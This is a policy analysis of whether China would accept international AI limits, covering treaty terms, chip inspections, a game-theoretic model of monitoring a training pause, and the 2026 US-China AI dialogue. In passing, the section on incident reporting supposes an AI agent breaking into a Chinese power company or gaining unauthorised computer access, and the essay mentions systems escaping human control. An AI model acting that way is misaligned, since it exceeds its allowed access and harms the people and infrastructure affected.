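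This reading also fits the looser rules that followed ChatGPT. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) links those rules to Beijing's wish to help Chinese companies catch up. China's leaders would probably resist any new limit that made catching up harder, whatever they thought about the dangers of AI.

There is also some evidence that China is bargaining. In its statement of 9 September, the Commerce Ministry said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States, but promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) notes that the statement came weeks before Xi was due to visit the White House. China Daily likewise combined an attack on the American proposal with support for talks. A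 government seeking concessions at the summit might well make such statements.

But almost any hostile statement could be an opening move in a negotiation, so the claim that China is bargaining is hard to disprove. It would be more convincing if Beijing had proposed terms, such as capping training runs if Washington let Nvidia sell its best chips to China. The ministry made no such offer. It was trying to prevent sanctions over distillation, and a government can want talks about sanctions without being willing to limit its own AI.

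Officials' statements deserve the most weight but are the least specific. Li and Xi want AI under human control, and Guo wants cooperation, but none of them has said in these statements whether China would train weaker models to get either. State newspapers usually stay close to the government's position, though their language can be much harsher than its diplomats'. Their complaints make the second reading the most likely for September. Chinese leaders could fully agree with those complaints and still refuse equal limits, because they would also reduce China's growth somewhat.

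## Do these motives help or hinder an international agreement?

China can protect jobs, censor chatbots and discipline its own companies without help from any other government, but it can't prevent an American AI system from causing damage in China or stop American companies from pulling further ahead. It therefore has good reasons, apart from existential risk, to want some international agreements, such as one to report dangerous accidents, which China and the United States promised to do in September 2026. A joint cap on training is much harder to reach, because it would have to benefit the United States too and would require inspections that neither government would welcome.

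### What Beijing would want from a treaty

| Motive | Can China satisfy it alone? | Terms China would favour | Terms China would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting jobs | Mostly, through permits and labour law | Freedom to restrict AI at home; perhaps shared rules on automation | Duties to admit foreign AI services that replace workers |
| Controlling information | Mostly, through filtering, registration and blocking | Limits on publishing powerful models' weights; action against political rumours made with AI | Foreign auditors judging what its chatbots may say |
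| Keeping the Party in power | Yes for Chinese companies, no for American systems | Accident warnings; safeguards on American systems | Inspections of police and military data centres |
| Rivalry with the United States | No | Limits that bind American companies at least as tightly; access to chips | A freeze that keeps both the gap and the chip controls |

Jobs are almost entirely a domestic matter. But a Chinese factory that keeps surplus workers may lose orders to foreign competitors, so Beijing could benefit from an international rule that slowed automation everywhere. A deal with the United States alone wouldn't be enough, because the factory also competes with companies in Vietnam and Germany. The rule would apply to employers, not to laboratories training new models.

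Censors have more to gain from foreign cooperation. Beijing can block a foreign chatbot, but if an American company publishes a powerful model's weights, copies can spread into China. Chen Yixin, the security minister, also worries about "hostile forces" using AI to spread political rumours, and some of them are outside his reach. Beijing might therefore ask for limits on publishing weights, or for American help against the rumours. The second request would probably harm the talks, because an American government could promise to stop people using AI to design a virus but could hardly agree that criticism of the Party is a comparable threat.

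The Party's concern for its own survival gives Beijing a reason to seek promises from Washington. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders fear an American system could cause chaos in China. If so, they need to know what American companies are doing to prevent it. They would probably have to offer similar information in return.

Rivalry is an unreliable basis for a treaty, because China's relative position can improve only if America's gets worse. In Gan's model, which uses invented units, China would gain 1.4 from a pause if it expected a race to cut its share of control from 50% to 30%, even without a risk of catastrophe. But the United States would refuse, because it would save 0.6 in development costs and give up control worth 0.8.

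Both countries might still agree if each expected to lose the race, but Trump doesn't expect the US to lose. In September he said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By most measurements, it is four to nine months.

### Do worries at home make a treaty cheaper to join?

Domestic motives might make a cap on training easier for China to accept, even if they don't make China want one. A cap would slow China's growth somewhat, but it would also delay the disruption that more capable models bring.

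This benefit is smaller than it looks, because China can get most of it without a treaty. Suppose a cap would cost China 100 billion yuan a year in lost growth and spare it 30 billion in unemployment and unrest, so that joining seems to cost 70 billion. If labour rules costing 10 billion would prevent the same harm, the cap saves China only that 10 billion, and joining costs 90 billion. Domestic worries make a treaty much cheaper for China only if its own measures are expensive or don't work. For example, the cap would save China more if AI agents became so easy to install that officials couldn't stop employers from using them.

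China's existing regulation could also make a treaty easier to carry out. Officials already register chatbots, and developers have to test them. But the rules exempt laboratories that don't offer a model to the public, and a cap on training would have to cover those laboratories too. The tests also focus on forbidden content rather than loss of control.

Domestic motives may help most by limiting opposition inside the government. Labour officials and censors would lose little from a cap, so they would have less reason to oppose one than companies or the officials responsible for growth. That would help if Xi already wants an agreement, but labour officials and censors are unlikely to persuade him to seek one.

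### Inspections and secrecy

A country that accepts a cap needs to know whether its rival is keeping to it. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as his example, shows how much checking this could involve. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, and would then pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only at audited sites.

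Inspectors would have to find fairly small sites. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden data centre with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little under ten months, and one with 100,000 would take about a month. Inspectors would also need to look inside the sites they knew about, because the same chips can run models for customers by day and train a forbidden one at night.

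Beijing would have ordinary reasons to refuse a full count of its chips. The count would show Washington how many Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China and how well Huawei's production was going. American officials could use both facts to tighten export controls. Some data centres also do work for the police and the army, which Beijing would want to keep secret.

Nuclear power is the strongest precedent for inspection. International inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites in China and work alongside Chinese agencies that remain under the Party's control, so Beijing can accept foreign inspectors when it sees a benefit. But it can let them into a power station without revealing its weapons programme, whereas a single data centre may hold commercial, police and military work.

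American leaders don't want to reveal much either. After the September summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about sharing technology, not inspections, but American companies would have similar reasons to keep Chinese auditors away from their research.

McGuire goes further and says any agreement that limits Chinese AI would be impossible to verify. He doesn't explain why inspectors couldn't count chips, so his claim seems to be more about what Beijing would permit than about what is technically possible.

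### Why a long pause gets harder to police

A pause might become less stable over time, even with inspectors in place. Gan uses his model of a leader and a follower to ask how much monitoring is needed to stop either from secretly training a stronger AI model, and whether they would be willing to pay for it.

In his example, both countries stop improving their models for 36 months but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, so its time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, even though neither country's best permitted model has changed.

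Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat without catching every case. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to the follower, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Cheating is worth 1.0 if the leader responds in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. If the chance of discovery in time is 32%, cheating is worth about 2.5 on average, so the follower gains nothing by it.

But a 32% chance of discovery within six months takes twice as much monitoring as the same chance within 12 months. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause before monitoring costs, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 is enough if the countries have at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need.

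This table shows the last month in which cooperation holds if the price of monitoring changes, or if a country needs extra time to restart after it discovers cheating:

| Price of monitoring | Restarts at once | Needs one month | Needs two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As assumed | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never holds | Never holds | Never holds |

By month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, Gan's calculation no longer applies, because the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. The figure doesn't mean that cooperation collapses in that month.

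These dates depend on several assumptions:

- Gan chose the value of cooperation and the price of monitoring himself, and says that the dates aren't estimates of how long a real treaty would last.
- Monitoring never produces a false alarm, and a country that discovers cheating really does restart.
- The follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, however many chips the leader added. If that time also shrank, cooperation could end at month 12.4.
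- Passing the paused leader is a decisive victory, even though in Gan's own simulation the leader would still finish first.
- Monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Gan mentions an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can itself threaten security, but he leaves that cost out.

The last assumption probably makes the result too optimistic for China. If Chinese leaders thought opening their data centres was as bad as doubling the price of monitoring, there would be no agreement in Gan's example. Even at the level of monitoring that just deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it, and a cautious government might not accept that risk.

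### What Gan's model implies without existential risk

Without the risk of catastrophe, the pause is worth only 0.6 to each country instead of 1.5, and cheating is more tempting. Inspectors would then need a 70% chance of catching a cheat in time instead of 32%. At Gan's price for monitoring, reaching 70% would cost each country about 2.7 at the start of the pause, more than four times what the pause is worth to it.

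Monitoring would have to become almost 80% cheaper before such an agreement could begin. Gan reports a similar problem when he replaces his assumed risks with those from his simulation. If unrestrained development has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe rather than 75%, cooperation ends at month 0.1.

A pause could regain some of its value for China if its leaders feared a loss of control that threatened only the Party. But the United States would need its own reason to accept monitoring, because in Gan's model the country that gains less sets the limit on it. American leaders are unlikely to accept inspections to keep the Chinese Communist Party in power. A training cap therefore requires a danger that both governments fear, though their reasons for fearing it can differ.

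China's wish to keep using AI would make an agreement harder to monitor. The AI Plus plan needs more data centres even if companies stop training stronger models, and any chip that runs AI for a factory could also be used in a secret training run. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips, the response time would stay at 12 months. But Beijing would have to give up some of the deployment it wants, and Chinese chipmakers would lose customers.

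### Chips as the price of an agreement

China would probably ask for access to American chips in return for agreeing to limits on AI. Looking back on the 2024 talks, McGuire thinks Beijing sees any dialogue on AI safety as a way to get technology. The more recent evidence is mixed. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls did not come up when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026 (聯合新聞網, *川習會倒數4天！美中同意建立AI對話機制 美財長曝談判「非常成功」*).

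So China can talk about AI risks without first getting chips. But the September meeting was about exchanging information, which requires China to give up little. China would have much more reason to demand something in return if Washington asked it to limit training.

China may also want different chips now. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Permission to buy more H200s might therefore not persuade Beijing to join an agreement. It might care more about chip-making equipment, or about renting better chips abroad, which the United States restricted further on 16 November. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new restrictions.

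Letting China have more chips would make an agreement harder to enforce, because China could catch up faster if it cheated. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Cooperation could never begin at the assumed cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

Washington could offer concessions that wouldn't give China more computing power, such as lower tariffs or a promise not to punish Chinese companies for distillation. But if Beijing's main worry is falling permanently behind, tariff cuts on farm products are unlikely to be enough.

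### Local officials and hidden training runs

Suppose Xi accepts a cap and means to keep it. Chinese companies and local governments could still break it.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems. National regulators would license large models and could stop training runs, prosecute people and dissolve companies. They would also be independent of politicians. No Chinese agency can be independent of the Party in that sense, so a treaty that relied on such independence would probably fail in China. Requiring competent inspectors whose work foreigners could check would be more realistic.

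Even a central government determined to enforce an agreement would have trouble with local officials. A city that has spent billions of yuan to attract an AI company gains jobs, tax revenue and prestige from the company's success. City officials could warn the company before an inspection, delay the paperwork or accept a false report about how it was using its chips.

After Beijing began a national campaign against smog in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong similarly protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Beijing could also send teams to inspect AI development and have the Party committees inside companies report on training. But a secret training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, so it would be harder to detect than smog, which residents can see.

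Job protection would be easier to enforce locally than a cap on training. Officials in Wuhan had their own reason to hold back robotaxis, because the angry drivers were in their city. A training cap would give them no such benefit. They would give up a local company's growth for a safer world, or for a better Chinese position in talks they had no part in.

Companies could also stay within a cap and still defeat its purpose. They might combine several smaller models, each below the limit, into a stronger system, or give one permitted model far more computing power when it answers questions, which can improve its results without a larger training run. Inspectors would therefore have to test what models can do as well as count the operations used to train them. American companies could use the same methods, so this isn't a reason to distrust China in particular.

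### Conditions for talking

Before the September talks, the most specific account of what Beijing might want came in a social media post by the state broadcaster China Central Television. The Center for American Progress says observers widely took the post as a signal of China's conditions. One was that the two countries distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. The other was that Washington first prove that any rules bind American companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and submitting it to outside audits.

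Distinguishing security from competition would help China and the United States reach a narrow deal. Both governments could agree that an AI agent shutting down a hospital is a security threat. A cap on training is much harder to classify, because it would limit both dangerous and useful systems. China could also use the distinction to argue that export controls, which Washington describes as a security measure, are really about competition.

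The Center thinks the United States has already met most of the post's request to bind American companies. American officials had restricted the release of some Anthropic and OpenAI models, while Chinese open-weight models were exempt. Several American states were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028. The Center seems to overstate how much the United States has done. Washington had kept its rules for releasing models secret, so Beijing couldn't check how strictly they applied, and a state law isn't a commitment by the federal government.

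The post also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is closer to an offer than anything the Commerce Ministry said that month, though a broadcaster's post doesn't commit the government.

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. That would be a good argument against an American pause that didn't depend on China, but it's a poor one against a joint pause unless China has been asked and has refused. There is no public sign that Washington has proposed equal limits. After the summit, Trump ruled out slowing down regardless of what China did, saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

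### What the two governments have agreed

The meeting between Bessent and He on 20 September included the first official dialogue on AI under Trump's second administration. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. This arrangement gives AI a regular slot and senior negotiators, but it also lets either government exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or soybeans.

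Xi and Trump confirmed the arrangement at their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September. They promised a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round by November, and a separate channel for AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If China did agree, it was opposed to new limits.

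The announcement omitted most of the details the channel would need to work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents the countries would report or what they would tell each other.

The September results fell well short of what the Center for American Progress had hoped for. It had proposed five things:

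- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
- a definition of the threats that would justify slowing development;
- a working group on how each country was using tests and restrictions to do so;
- a declaration that both would publish research on making AI safe and controllable;
- a joint statement in which the presidents would commit to discussing the pace of AI.

The governments agreed to something like the red phone. They also set up regular talks, but on risks and benefits in general. The announcements contained nothing about the speed of development, a definition of a serious threat or shared research.

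On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Observers had expected the next round to take place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi and Trump met there on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination to guard against AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But reports of the summit don't mention a separate session of the AI dialogue.

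聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue, but in December it was still unclear whether that meeting had taken place. If the date was right, the round was due a week after the leaders left Shenzhen, so its absence from the summit doesn't mean the dialogue had collapsed. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

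The Shenzhen meeting did produce one apparent agreement. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement wasn't in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

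The pledge goes slightly beyond what McGuire expected. In 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he thought they would probably accept such a limit only for nuclear weapons. But both armies can keep the pledge while using AI to find targets and plan attacks, so it would restrict them very little. It also sets no limit on how powerful a model either country may build.

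Trump's statements in November don't show a clear policy. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

### Deals that need less than a cap

A system for reporting incidents requires the least of China, and ordinary motives are enough to support it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, an early warning could help engineers contain it and stop Chinese leaders from mistaking an accident for an attack. They would want that warning even if they were sure AI could never cause extinction.

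Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government must first make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on how bad an incident has to be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

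Secrecy could still weaken the channel. A company might hide an accident from its government, and a government might not want to admit that its hospitals were easy to attack. Officials would also report an incident only after the harm had begun. Even so, reporting an incident is much easier than proving that nobody in the country is training a forbidden model.

An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals would be more demanding. Even McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in this, because a biological weapon made with AI's help could harm both. Beijing's fear for public order and Party rule gives it enough reason to join. The difficulty is that China wants the influence it gains from free open-weight models, which anyone can download.

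China's draft export licences show that Beijing may accept some restrictions on its best models. But a criminal inside China could still download the weights. A serious agreement would need China and the United States to test models for dangerous abilities before anyone published them, at home or abroad. Chinese censors would probably welcome such testing, but companies that depend on open models to attract customers would not, and American developers of open models might object as well.

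Sharing safety research could be easier for China than for the United States. The Center for American Progress argues that better methods of controlling AI give no country a lasting advantage, so both should publish them. But China, as the follower, can use American research without paying for it, and methods that make a model obey its developer could also help a Chinese company stop its model from discussing Tiananmen. American officials might hesitate to publish for that reason, even if publication made Chinese systems less likely to escape human control.

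A cap on training would be harder for China to accept than any of these. It would have to give up some growth, open its data centres to inspection and trust that the United States was doing the same. Fear of job losses or of uncensored chatbots wouldn't justify this, because Beijing has easier ways to deal with both. Fear of falling permanently behind might, if the terms held back American companies, but Washington would then need a separate reason to accept them. Fear of a system that nobody controls could give both governments a reason. For Beijing, the danger such a system poses to Party rule could be enough, but its public statements so far don't show that it fears this danger enough to limit its own laboratories.
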